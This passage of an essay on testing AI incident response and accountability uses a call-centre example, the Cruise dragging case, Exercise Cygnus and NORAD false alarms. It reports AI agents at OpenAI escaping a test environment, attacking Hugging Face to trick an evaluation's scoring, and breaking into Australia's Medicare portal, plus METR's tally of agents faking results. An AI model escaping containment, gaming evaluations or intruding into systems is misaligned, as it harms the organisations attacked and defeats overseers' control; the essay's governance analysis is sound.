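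The investigators could not question the main research model. They had six days at OpenAI and could not have covered the material without AI, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. An inquiry into a human organisation would be unlikely to let a suspect's colleague summarise the files. The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying but could not rule it out.

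Hugging Face's records offer a partial check on OpenAI's account, because OpenAI did not control them. The two companies broadly agree on when the agents were inside Hugging Face, but differ by several hours on when the agents first controlled an outside computer. The difference may only reflect what each company could see.

The accounts also differ about the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred from its records that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the evaluation. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. The second explanation has better evidence, and it implies that locking away the answers would not have removed the agents' reason for attacking.

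Aviation has a stronger arrangement, in which the NTSB sets the scope of its own crash investigations and can subpoena evidence. The manufacturer helps because it knows the aircraft best, but it doesn't decide which questions investigators may ask. The NTSB's findings on the 737 MAX went against Boeing's assumptions. AI has no equivalent body. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with broad access that includes running the models involved.

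Such investigators would need access to the staff as well as the models. In the OpenAI case, the most useful evidence would be the messages that on-call staff exchanged on 27 June, the information that leaders received before the restart, and any rule that either group had for when to stop an evaluation.

### Near misses and successful responses

Including near misses makes the sample of incidents larger and less biased towards disaster. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report them to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names before it shares a report, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported within ten days. The system addresses the weakness that the Therac-25 exposed, because it collects reports from many organisations in one place and the manufacturer doesn't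 decide which ones count.

OpenAI had at least three near misses before the breach. An agent tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May, responders saw agents scanning the network on 27 June, and an internal service crashed on 4 July. With a shared reporting system, other companies could have learned in May that agents given impossible tasks look for ways out of their environment. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The collection can show which failures recur, but it can't show how often they happen without the number of tests that went well.

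Voluntary reports have the same limitation. People report what they notice and feel safe admitting, so a rise in reports might mean that danger has increased or that people trust the reporting process more. Organisations can better estimate how often things go wrong by reconstructing a random sample of ordinary alerts each month in the same way as incidents, whether or not anything went wrong.

Successful responses deserve the same treatment. After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI's staff found the compromised service, shut it down that day and informed the software's developer the next day. Hugging Face removed an intruder that was carrying out thousands of actions a day. For each response, an investigator could ask who received which information, and whether the response would still have worked at three in the morning or with a different person on duty. Some successes turn out to depend on luck.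 The agents drew attention on 4 July only because they overloaded the service, and a group that put less load on it might have kept its access for longer.

The emergency call centre could collect this evidence with little extra work. The doctors in its planted-error programme already review a random sample of real calls, so the software would only have to record how long each corrected call had waited and how long the supervisor took. If a caller later died after a wrong ranking, investigators could compare that evening with hundreds of others. They might find that the supervisor was unusually slow, or that she took no longer than her colleagues normally did and other callers had survived because they rang on quieter evenings.

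## Testing whether accountability follows

Accountability needs its own tests because the call centre might switch off a faulty ranking within minutes and still never tell the woman in the example why her husband's ambulance came late, or who could have prevented it. An inquiry can compare a fatal evening with hundreds of others only if someone kept the records and hands them over.

### Five steps

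Accountability can break down at five points, and testers can check each one separately.

| Step | What testers check | How the call centre could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A record exists | Staff can retrieve what the system and the supervisor did | The supplier deleted the model version that ranked the call |
| An outsider can obtain it | Someone without inside contacts receives it | The centre tells the widow that the logs belong to the supplier |
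| Someone identifies a responsible person | The record leads to a named person who had real control over the decision | Three managers each name one of the others |
| That person gives an explanation | An outsider can check it against the record | A letter states only that staff followed procedure |
| A remedy or sanction follows | The victim receives something, or the people responsible have to change something | An inquiry recommends a second supervisor and nobody hires one |

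A complainant usually needs all five steps to succeed. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 59% of cases (0.9⁵) would get through them all. Testers should therefore report the step where each case stopped, because the 90% average would make the process look much more reliable than it is for complainants.

Testers can stage the first four steps with an ordinary decision that harmed nobody, but not the last, since it would be absurd to discipline someone over an exercise. To test that step, they can take the last 20 complaints the centre upheld, check whether each complainant received what the centre promised, and visit the control room to see whether the promised changes are still in place.

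### Mock recalls

Drug manufacturers must be able to find a bad batch after it leaves the factory. American rules require a system that can readily show where each batch went. Under the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice, manufacturers should regularly evaluate their recall arrangements, both during and outside office hours, and consider holding a mock recall.

In a mock recall, somebody from outside the distribution department picks a batch without warning and times how long staff take to list every customer who received any of it. The recorded quantities must then add up to the amount made. Suppose the factory made 10,000 packs. The records show 9,300 shipped to 14 wholesalers, 600 still in the warehouse and 60 kept as samples, which leaves 40 packs unexplained. These may be a counting error or may be in a pharmacy that would never receive the recall notice. Some firms also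 phone a few customers to check that somebody answers.

When the FDA orders a manufacturer to track a medical device, such as an implanted pacemaker, the manufacturer must by law report where a device is within three working days if it has not yet reached a patient, or identify the patient within ten working days if it has. The manufacturer must also audit its tracking system every six months for the first three years of distribution and at least once a year after that, using a statistically meaningful sample. The AI reporting laws described below set deadlines but do not require companies to rehearse meeting them.

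A mock recall shows whether the records lead to the customers. It doesn't show whether the firm would admit that a recall was necessary.

### Requesting one past decision

An auditor could test the call centre in the same way by picking one past call and asking for everything about it within two working days. She should draw it from the phone network's log, because a call missing from the centre's own records could never come up in a draw from those records. The call should be about five months old, since the AI Act will require providers and deployers to keep automatic logs for at least six. She asks for:

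- the model version that ranked the call, with its settings at the time
- the recording, the transcript and the place in the queue that the system chose
- the name of the supervisor on duty and the number of calls on her screen
- the times at which she opened, moved or dismissed the call, if she did
- the manager who set the staffing for that shift, and the person at the supplier who approved that model version
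- a one-page explanation of the ranking and of what the supervisor did about it

The fifth item is the most likely to be missing. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that investigators need the organisational context of a failure as well as the technical context, including changes made after release, oversight structures and the routes staff use to escalate problems. Ordinary software logs contain little of this.

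The auditor then needs an equivalent of counting the packs. She can run the stored recording through the archived model version and check whether the call gets the same rank. If it doesn't, either the record is incomplete or the system gives different answers to the same input, and the centre should find out which. She can also start from the model version and trace every call it ranked. If the phone network carried 1,812 calls in a week and the ranking log contains 1,797, the centre needs to explain why 15 calls are missing from the log.

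To test the second step, the caller whose case came up could volunteer to request, as a member of the public, the same information the auditor requested. In the EU, data protection law gives the centre one month to answer a person's request for their own data, with extensions for complex requests. The AI Act will add a right to an explanation when a decision with legal or similarly significant effects relies on a high-risk system. If the auditor gets a full file in two days and the caller gets nothing in a month, the centre keeps good records but shares them only with auditors.

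One request can expose a broken process but can't show how often it fails. Even if the centre answered 30 randomly chosen requests perfectly, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. The auditor should also check when staff created each entry, because a file written the night before the deadline is not a record of what happened.

### Legal reporting deadlines

Organisations also have to report some failures without waiting for a request. Testers can use the legal deadlines as pass marks.

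| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system, to the authority in the country where the incident happened | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
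| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
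| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to the state | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Frontier models are the most powerful general-purpose models, which California defines by the amount of computing used to train them. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Only the last can be reportable before anyone is hurt, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The final version of the RAISE Act adopts the same definition.

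In the call centre case, the supplier has the main duty. The centre has to inform the supplier immediately, and then the authorities. Under Article 73, the days are counted from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the centre leaves a hospital's letter about a death unread for a week, the supplier may have three days left. Testers could send the centre a letter marked as an exercise and time each handover until the supplier has a draft report ready.

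All these deadlines start when someone learns of or establishes an incident, so a company that looks less carefully has longer to report. Testers should also record when the information first became available, which is when the time limit starts for nuclear crews. Before recording any dates, they will have to define them. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's draft template has fields for when an incident started, ended and was detected, but doesn't define these terms. The "end" could be the day the supplier fixed the software or the day the last patient recovered.

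*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of NIST workshop slides, warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report followed by a full one, so a short deadline need not force anyone to guess the cause. The slides also warn against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond, and that warning is harder to answer.

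### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), causing serious injuries.

Cruise spoke to regulators the next day. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. In several meetings, staff relied on a video of the collision to show the dragging and did not mention it aloud, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and had learned of the rest from another agency. It received the full video on 13 October. Cruise also left the dragging out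 of its written reports to the federal road safety regulator.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the collision, citing safety and misrepresentation. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, recalled 950 cars, and lost its chief executive in November and nine other executives in December. The fines came later and were small for a company of its size: $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal regulator, and $500,000 in a criminal case in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report.

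The first step of accountability worked, since Cruise had the video within hours. A tester who checked only whether the company had shown regulators the evidence might have passed Cruise on the second step too. It would be better to check what the regulators knew afterwards. In a mock disclosure, testers could ask the recipient to write down what happened, then compare that account with the record. If the account leaves out the worst fact, the disclosure has failed, however much of the video was shown.

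Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that the evidence established intent to mislead them. Cruise paid for the investigation, but the finding matters for testing because it means an honest company could fail in the same way. The nuclear industry's rule that notifications must be both timely and accurate would have caught the failure.

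### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia without the safeguards that public models have. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal, which holds aggregate figures on the national health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said that the agent had obtained health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

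Most of the timeline comes from nearly 100 pages of government emails and messages that a minister released in November after a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of old runs | 55 |
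| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 98 |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry | 110 |

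(The access took place early on 19 June in eastern Australia, so by local dates the email came after 83 days.)

OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for up to 55 of the 84 days, and it knew for at least 29. A 15-day deadline from discovery would have brought the email forward to day 70, and a 72-hour deadline to day 58. A company would need better detection to shorten the time before discovery. OpenAI had kept the records, but nobody had looked at them. The company is now searching its agents' activity back to November 2025, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* puts the cost of the search at more than $500,000 a day.

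None of the laws in the earlier table would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, because they only require reports to European, Californian or New York authorities. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that they could choose whether to notify the government, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Outsiders could therefore obtain the record only because OpenAI chose to offer it.

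The government was slow as well. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. Staff rated the incident as low impact, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted to know why government systems had not detected the breach. A simple test could have exposed part of the problem by sending a labelled notice to the inbox and timing how long it took to reach somebody who could act.

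One exchange in the released messages shows accountability affecting behaviour before any inquiry had begun. On 19 September, a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had told Australia's AI Safety Institute and suggested contacting it soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

Kwon apologised at the hearing and gave two explanations. The first was that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before it spoke to those affected. The second, reported in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, was that people at the company had thought of the breach as a technical matter for technical staff. Both are plausible, but the second refers only to "people" and does not identify anyone who had the power to send the email in August. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian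 inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

The consequences so far have mostly been plans. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review whose full report it has not released. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a planned regulator with power to impose significant penalties, and a suggested offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The recommendations include considering time-bound reporting but set no rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards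 and criminal penalties*. That article is a repost of a news story, and the original would be better evidence.

Cruise faced a serious sanction within weeks because the DMV controlled its permission to operate. Australia had no permit to withdraw, and the harm there was much smaller. The best evidence that OpenAI has changed is a later hack, which Kwon said the company reported to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. That is only one case, and it happened when OpenAI was under intense scrutiny, so the inquiry should ask for the same dates again in a year.

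### 480 incidents from a public database

Prominent cases like these can't show how often accountability fails. To try to measure this, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They first screened its 1,365 records and kept 1,123 relevant ones from 2020 to 2026. In further rounds they removed deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, then based their results on the remaining 480.

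Software searched the reports for keywords and other signs that an organisation had followed the rules in the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and the voluntary risk framework of the US standards institute NIST. It then classified each incident under each rule as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

| What the software looked for | Result |
|---|---|
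| Monitoring after release (AI Act) | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| A report of a serious incident (AI Act) | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents to which the rule applied |
| Accountability structures (NIST) | Absent in 91.5% |
| Recall, suspension or withdrawal of the system (NIST) | Present in 57.5% |
| Compliance with data protection law (GDPR) | Too little evidence to tell in 92.2% of 219 incidents |

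Organisations apparently withdraw AI systems more often than they leave visible evidence of who was responsible for them. Mumtaz and colleagues add that most withdrawals came after harm had occurred and under outside pressure. An organisation can evidently withdraw a system without taking the steps that should lead to that decision.

"Non-compliant" doesn't mean that anyone broke the law. NIST's framework is voluntary, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems had not started, and many of the incidents happened before the Act existed. News reports also rarely mention a company's monitoring, even when the company has some. Mumtaz and colleagues distinguish missing evidence from a legal finding, and they leave checking their software against expert judgements to future work.

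The software counted 87.5% of the 24 incidents that organisations detected themselves as at least partially compliant with the monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders found. But one of the signs it used to assess monitoring was how the incident came to light, so an organisation that detected its own failure was likely to score well by definition. The seventeenfold difference therefore provides little evidence about the benefits of monitoring.

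The finding that outsiders detected 95% of incidents needs similar caution, because failures that companies catch and fix quietly never enter the database. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study in which people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which implies that automated monitors reported most of the rest.

The study is more convincing as a measure of how much an outsider can learn from public reports, because missing evidence then counts as a result. Researchers could extend it by picking 50 of the 480 incidents at random, asking each organisation for its records, and counting how many send something useful.

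### The moral crumple zone

Tests of accountability could end up directing blame at the overseer, because hers is the easiest name to find in any of them. She is on the rota and the software logs her every click, but nobody logs the budget meeting at which a manager decided against hiring a second overseer.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and its makers, despite having had limited control over what happened. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

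Overseers do sometimes deserve blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause but also faulted Uber for weak oversight of its operators and for failing to guard against their complacency. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. One can find it odd that she alone faced criminal charges, even if she was at fault.

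A test can detect a crumple zone by comparing control with consequences. For each case, investigators list everyone who could have changed the outcome, what they knew, what they could do, how long they had, and what happened to them afterwards. After the heart attack in the invented example, the list might look like this:

| Person | What they knew | What they could do, and in what time | Consequence |
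|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The call was on her screen, ranked low | Move it, within 4 seconds | Written warning |
| Staffing manager | Flagged calls had risen to 40 an hour | Add a second supervisor, over six weeks | None |
| Supplier's product manager | Two other centres had complained about "indigestion" calls | Correct the model or warn customers, over three months | None |

One such table could be the result of bad luck. But if the centre's last 20 inquiries led to 14 sanctions or retraining orders, all for supervisors, and in 10 of those cases the supervisor had less than a minute to act, its supervisors are a crumple zone.

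Testers can also examine the people who assign blame. They write two versions of a case file that differ only in how long the misplaced call was on the supervisor's screen, 4 seconds or 4 minutes. They give each version to a separate group of 20 managers who normally handle complaints and ask how much of the responsibility was hers. If the average is about 60% in both groups, the managers are judging her by her position and ignoring what she could have done.

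## How far a passed test can be trusted

Suppose the call centre's staff pass 20 drills in a row. The centre's director might conclude that they would pass nearly all similar drills, that they would cope with a real ranking failure, and that they would still cope after the supplier's next software update. Each conclusion needs its own evidence because each goes beyond the 20 drills in a different way.

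### Twenty clean drills

Let p be the share of drills that staff would fail in the long run. If the drills are independent and equally hard, the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Staff who fail one drill in 20 on average would still pass 20 in a row 36% of the time, so 20 straight passes don't rule out a failure rate of 5%.

To find the highest rate that the record leaves open, statisticians often look for the p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

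(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 20 drills, 0.05^(1/20) is 0.861, so the bound is about 14%.

| Drills passed without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

3/n is a good approximation for long runs. At two drills a month, the centre would take ten months to run 20 drills and more than twelve years to run 299.

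The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the true rate may be far lower. It also depends only on the count, which makes it too cautious for things that are the same for every supervisor, such as the login settings.

One failure in 20 drills raises the bound to 22%. The centre can reasonably restart the count if it has removed the cause of the failure. But staff with a constant 10% chance of failing each drill will eventually pass 20 in a row, after about 72 drills on average. The centre should therefore publish its earlier failures alongside the 20 passes.

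The formula also assumes independence. Suppose the centre used only four supervisors, with five drills each. If a supervisor who passes once always passes, the centre has really tested four people, and the bound is 53%. For cases in between, an approximate correction is

effective number of drills = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of drills per supervisor and ρ (rho) is the correlation between one supervisor's results, from 0 to 1. With a ρ of 0.5, the 20 drills are worth fewer than seven independent ones, and the bound is about 36%. The clean record can't reveal ρ because every result was the same, so it is safer to use a different supervisor each time.

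Repeated drills may not be independent tests, because supervisors talk to one another and the same engineer at the supplier may answer the phone every time. If all the drills take place on quiet Sunday mornings, running more of them provides no evidence about how staff would respond on a Friday night.

### Whether exercises predict or improve real responses

Buser and colleagues found that scores on fictional weapons predicted the results of covert tests at airports, which is some evidence that a test score predicts real detection. The evidence on emergency exercises is weaker. An earlier paper, *The impacts of disaster exercises on participants*, notes that researchers generally assume exercises have many benefits but that few studies confirm them.

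More recent reviewers still ask for better evidence. In *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023) have "no doubt" that exercises are excellent for improving disaster planning and response, but call for more rigorous evaluation. Their review covered 29 articles, according to Evidence Aid's *Simulation exercises for disaster preparedness* (2024). In *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents* (2026), Baxter, Ahmed and Lee found little research on exercises for incidents that injure many children, and recommended high-quality studies with standard outcome measures.

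Organisations that hold emergency exercises more often seem to perform better, according to a summary of Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger's *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance* (2013). But the study was observational, and well-funded organisations may hold more exercises and also respond better for other reasons. A stronger study would randomly assign 40 call centres to hold drills monthly or twice a year, then compare how quickly they restored service after real outages. Small outages are probably common enough to give a result within a few years.

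Predicting how staff will perform is also a different aim from improving their performance. If staff fail a hard drill and learn from it, they will do better in the next emergency than their score predicts, so the learning that makes the drill useful also makes its score a poor prediction.

### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, about three years before Covid-19, the UK rehearsed an influenza pandemic in a three-day exercise called Exercise Cygnus. More than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency partnerships and prisons took part. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths.

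The country did not pass. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the organisers concluded that its plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. One of their 22 detailed lessons was that hospitals and social care could not expand their capacity enough, which would matter in a pandemic of almost any disease.

A committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017 without mentioning this main conclusion. A new board then took charge of the follow-up work, missed its 2018 deadline, and did not meet for a year from November 2018. In June 2020, during the pandemic, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Several witnesses told the inquiry that the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the EU without a deal, but the inquiry found that the board would have finished late anyway. Matt Hancock, who became health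 secretary in 2018, said he had found the board's existence reassuring.

Even if the government had passed, ministers could have claimed at most that it could manage the middle of an influenza pandemic. The scenario began in the seventh week, so participants could not test whether they could stop the virus early on. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that coordinate local emergency services, took part. No British exercise before Covid-19 had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns.

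The inquiry believes the UK would have been far better prepared if it had acted on the lessons of past exercises. This is plausible for hospital and social care capacity, but Cygnus produced no lessons about mass testing, though other exercises and outbreaks had already shown the need to plan for quarantine.

The Covid Inquiry found that governments had concentrated on holding exercises and writing reports, which "became an end in themselves". It recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts challenging the plans for it. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that the inquiry also wants each government to publish its findings from the exercise within three months and an action plan within six. These deadlines would help, but a government could meet both without fixing anything. An organisation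 should mark a lesson as complete only when people have repeated the part of the exercise they failed and passed it.

### Notice, rehearsal and targets

An announced test shows what people can do when they have prepared. This is useful because a team that fails with a week's notice is unlikely to do better without it. The call centre could measure the effect of notice by running similar scenarios with and without it. If staff passed 18 of 20 announced drills and 11 of 20 unannounced ones, the centre should base its plans for an ordinary night on the unannounced results.

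Rehearsal makes people faster, but it can also teach them to respond to cues specific to the drills. After several drills that begin with a hospital doctor's phone call, supervisors may learn to declare a ranking failure whenever a doctor phones. They would pass every drill but might still ignore a call-taker who mentions an odd ranking. The centre should keep some scenarios that nobody has practised and report those results separately.

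Scores become less informative when people have a strong incentive to raise them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In the early 2000s, English ambulance services had to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within 8 minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some services' recorded times bunched just below 8 minutes, and that some had altered their records.

The call centre's 15-minute limit could distort behaviour without anyone cheating. A supervisor who wants a good score would deal with a call that has waited 14 minutes before one that has waited 16, since the older call has already missed the limit. To discourage this, the centre could report the longest waits as well as the share of calls dealt with within 15 minutes. It should also compare its scores with a measure supervisors can't easily influence, such as hospital records of patients who arrived late. If the scores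 improve for a year and the number of late patients doesn't fall, staff have probably improved only at the test.

### When a result expires

Airlines have a different rule for each way a pilot's qualification can go out of date. The table compares the standard US rules with rules the call centre could adopt. Some airlines replace the standard rules with their own approved programme.

| What has changed | Airline rule | Possible rule for the call centre |
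|---|---|---|
| Time has passed | A captain needs a proficiency check every 12 months, and a check or simulator training within every 6 | Test every supervisor once a year, even if nothing seems to have changed |
| The person is out of practice | A pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within 90 days | A supervisor returning from long leave first handles a set of stored calls |
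| The machine is a different type | The pilot must pass a test for that type | Repeat the simulator trial when the centre buys a new ranking system |
| The machine is a new version of the same type | The regulator decides how much training the differences require, from reading a document to flying a simulator | Compare the errors of both software versions, then decide what to repeat |

The rule for new versions works only if someone judges the differences correctly. The FAA at first let pilots of the previous 737 model move to the MAX after computer-based training, and required simulator training only after the two crashes.

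An AI supplier could misjudge an update in the same way, even one that makes the system more accurate. Suppose the old version misplaces 20 calls in every 1,000, all of a kind that supervisors know well. They catch 80% of these errors and miss 4. The new version misplaces only 10 calls, but 8 of these errors are of an unfamiliar kind, and supervisors catch 30% of those. They now miss 6 errors, 5.6 of the unfamiliar kind and 0.4 of the familiar kind.

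The centre could find this out by running both versions on the same few thousand stored calls and sorting the errors by kind. If the new version makes new kinds of error, the centre should plant some of them before it relies on supervisors to catch them.

Frequent updates also keep the number of trials small. If the software changes every month and the centre holds two drills a month, it never has more than two clean drills on one version, and the bound is 78%. The centre can carry over results that don't depend on the model, such as whether supervisors can log in and switch the ranking off, but it can't assume that they will still notice the same share of errors.

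A change of staff affects the centre's overall hit rate. If 10 of the 40 supervisors tested last year leave, a quarter of the people whose results made up that rate no longer work there. The centre should recalculate the rate without them and test the new supervisors.

A higher workload can invalidate a test result even if the software and staff stay the same. In the queue model, increasing flagged calls by a sixth nearly tripled the share that missed the 15-minute limit. The centre should record the highest load at which staff passed, and run a new test before normal traffic exceeds that load.

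It helps to write these conditions into the result, as in "Between January and October, 20 supervisors each passed an unannounced drill on a Sunday morning, with version 4.2 of the software." A reader can then see that the drills don't cover version 5 or a Friday night.

### When a test causes harm

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed a mass Soviet missile attack that was actually a test scenario. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that simulation software used in a computer test had somehow fed the live warning display, although newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test was meant to run on an off-line backup system. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure.

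Ten fighters and the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war took off, though the president was not aboard. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was reportedly a minute from calling President Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches.

The defence secretary, Harold Brown, described the response in a memo to Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within about a minute, officers noticed that satellites and radars were working normally but showed no attack. They judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting from when the test data appeared.

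Brown found it reassuring that people had caught the error. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, lists five occasions between October 1979 and June 1980 when possible threats led senior officers to hold an emergency conference. All five ended safely, but with only five cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 45%. The political scientist Scott Sagan has also argued that officers might have reacted more drastically during a political crisis. The independent satellites and radars were a much better reason for confidence than this record.

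Routine checks caused false alarms too. NORAD tested its communication lines by sending messages laid out like real attack warnings, but with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty component changed some of the zeros, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD kept its computers running to find the cause, and when the fault recurred on 6 June, the bomber force took precautions again.

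In January 2018, an exercise in Hawaii led to a false public warning of an incoming missile. A supervisor had deliberately scheduled the drill for a shift change, when responding would be difficult, according to Radio World. The FCC, the US communications regulator, told the Senate that the recording that started the drill included both "exercise" and "this is not a drill". One employee believed the threat was real and sent the alert. Hawaii's emergency management agency did not require a second person to confirm it, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* states that the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system.

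The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 also began as a test. These cases suggest five safeguards:

- **Separate the test from the live system.** NORAD built a separate test facility for $16 million. Since OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, testers should try to break out of theirs before they rely on it.
- **Make test data impossible to mistake for real data.** NORAD changed its line-test messages so that they no longer looked like warnings. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recommends labels that remain attached when AI systems summarise or pass on exercise material, and access rights that expire.
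- **Leave an independent source of information untouched.** Staff can then check whether an alarming event is real.
- **Require a second person to approve any action that affects the public, and prepare a correction in advance.** Hawaii's agency had neither safeguard against a single employee's mistake nor a quick way to undo it.
- **Test the boundary itself.** In an isolated copy, testers can remove an exercise label on purpose and see whether the software blocks the message.

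Leaving one source untouched conflicts with the advice to introduce a fault early so that all its side effects appear. If the 1979 scenario had also appeared on the satellite and radar displays, officers would have had much less reason to doubt it. Testers should therefore use a copy of the system for any fault that affects every source. In a live drill at the call centre, they could leave the phone network's log unchanged so that the supervisor can always check which callers are real.

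### Comparing the methods

The ratings below are rough, since the cost and realism of any method depend on how carefully testers carry it out.

| Method | Realism | Cost | Repeatability | What a pass allows the organisation to claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Very low, since nobody handles a failure | Low | High | The required people, documents and controls exist |
| Computer model | Low | Low | High, but lower with language models as actors | The arrangement could work if the assumptions hold |
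| Tabletop exercise | Low | Low | Moderate, since discussions vary | These participants know the plan and agree on who decides |
| Simulator trial | Moderate to high | High | High | Crews like these handle the chosen failures in time when they expect a test |
| Operations-based exercise | High for tools and contacts | Moderate to high | Moderate, since staff learn from each drill | These people can carry out this response under the conditions of the drill |
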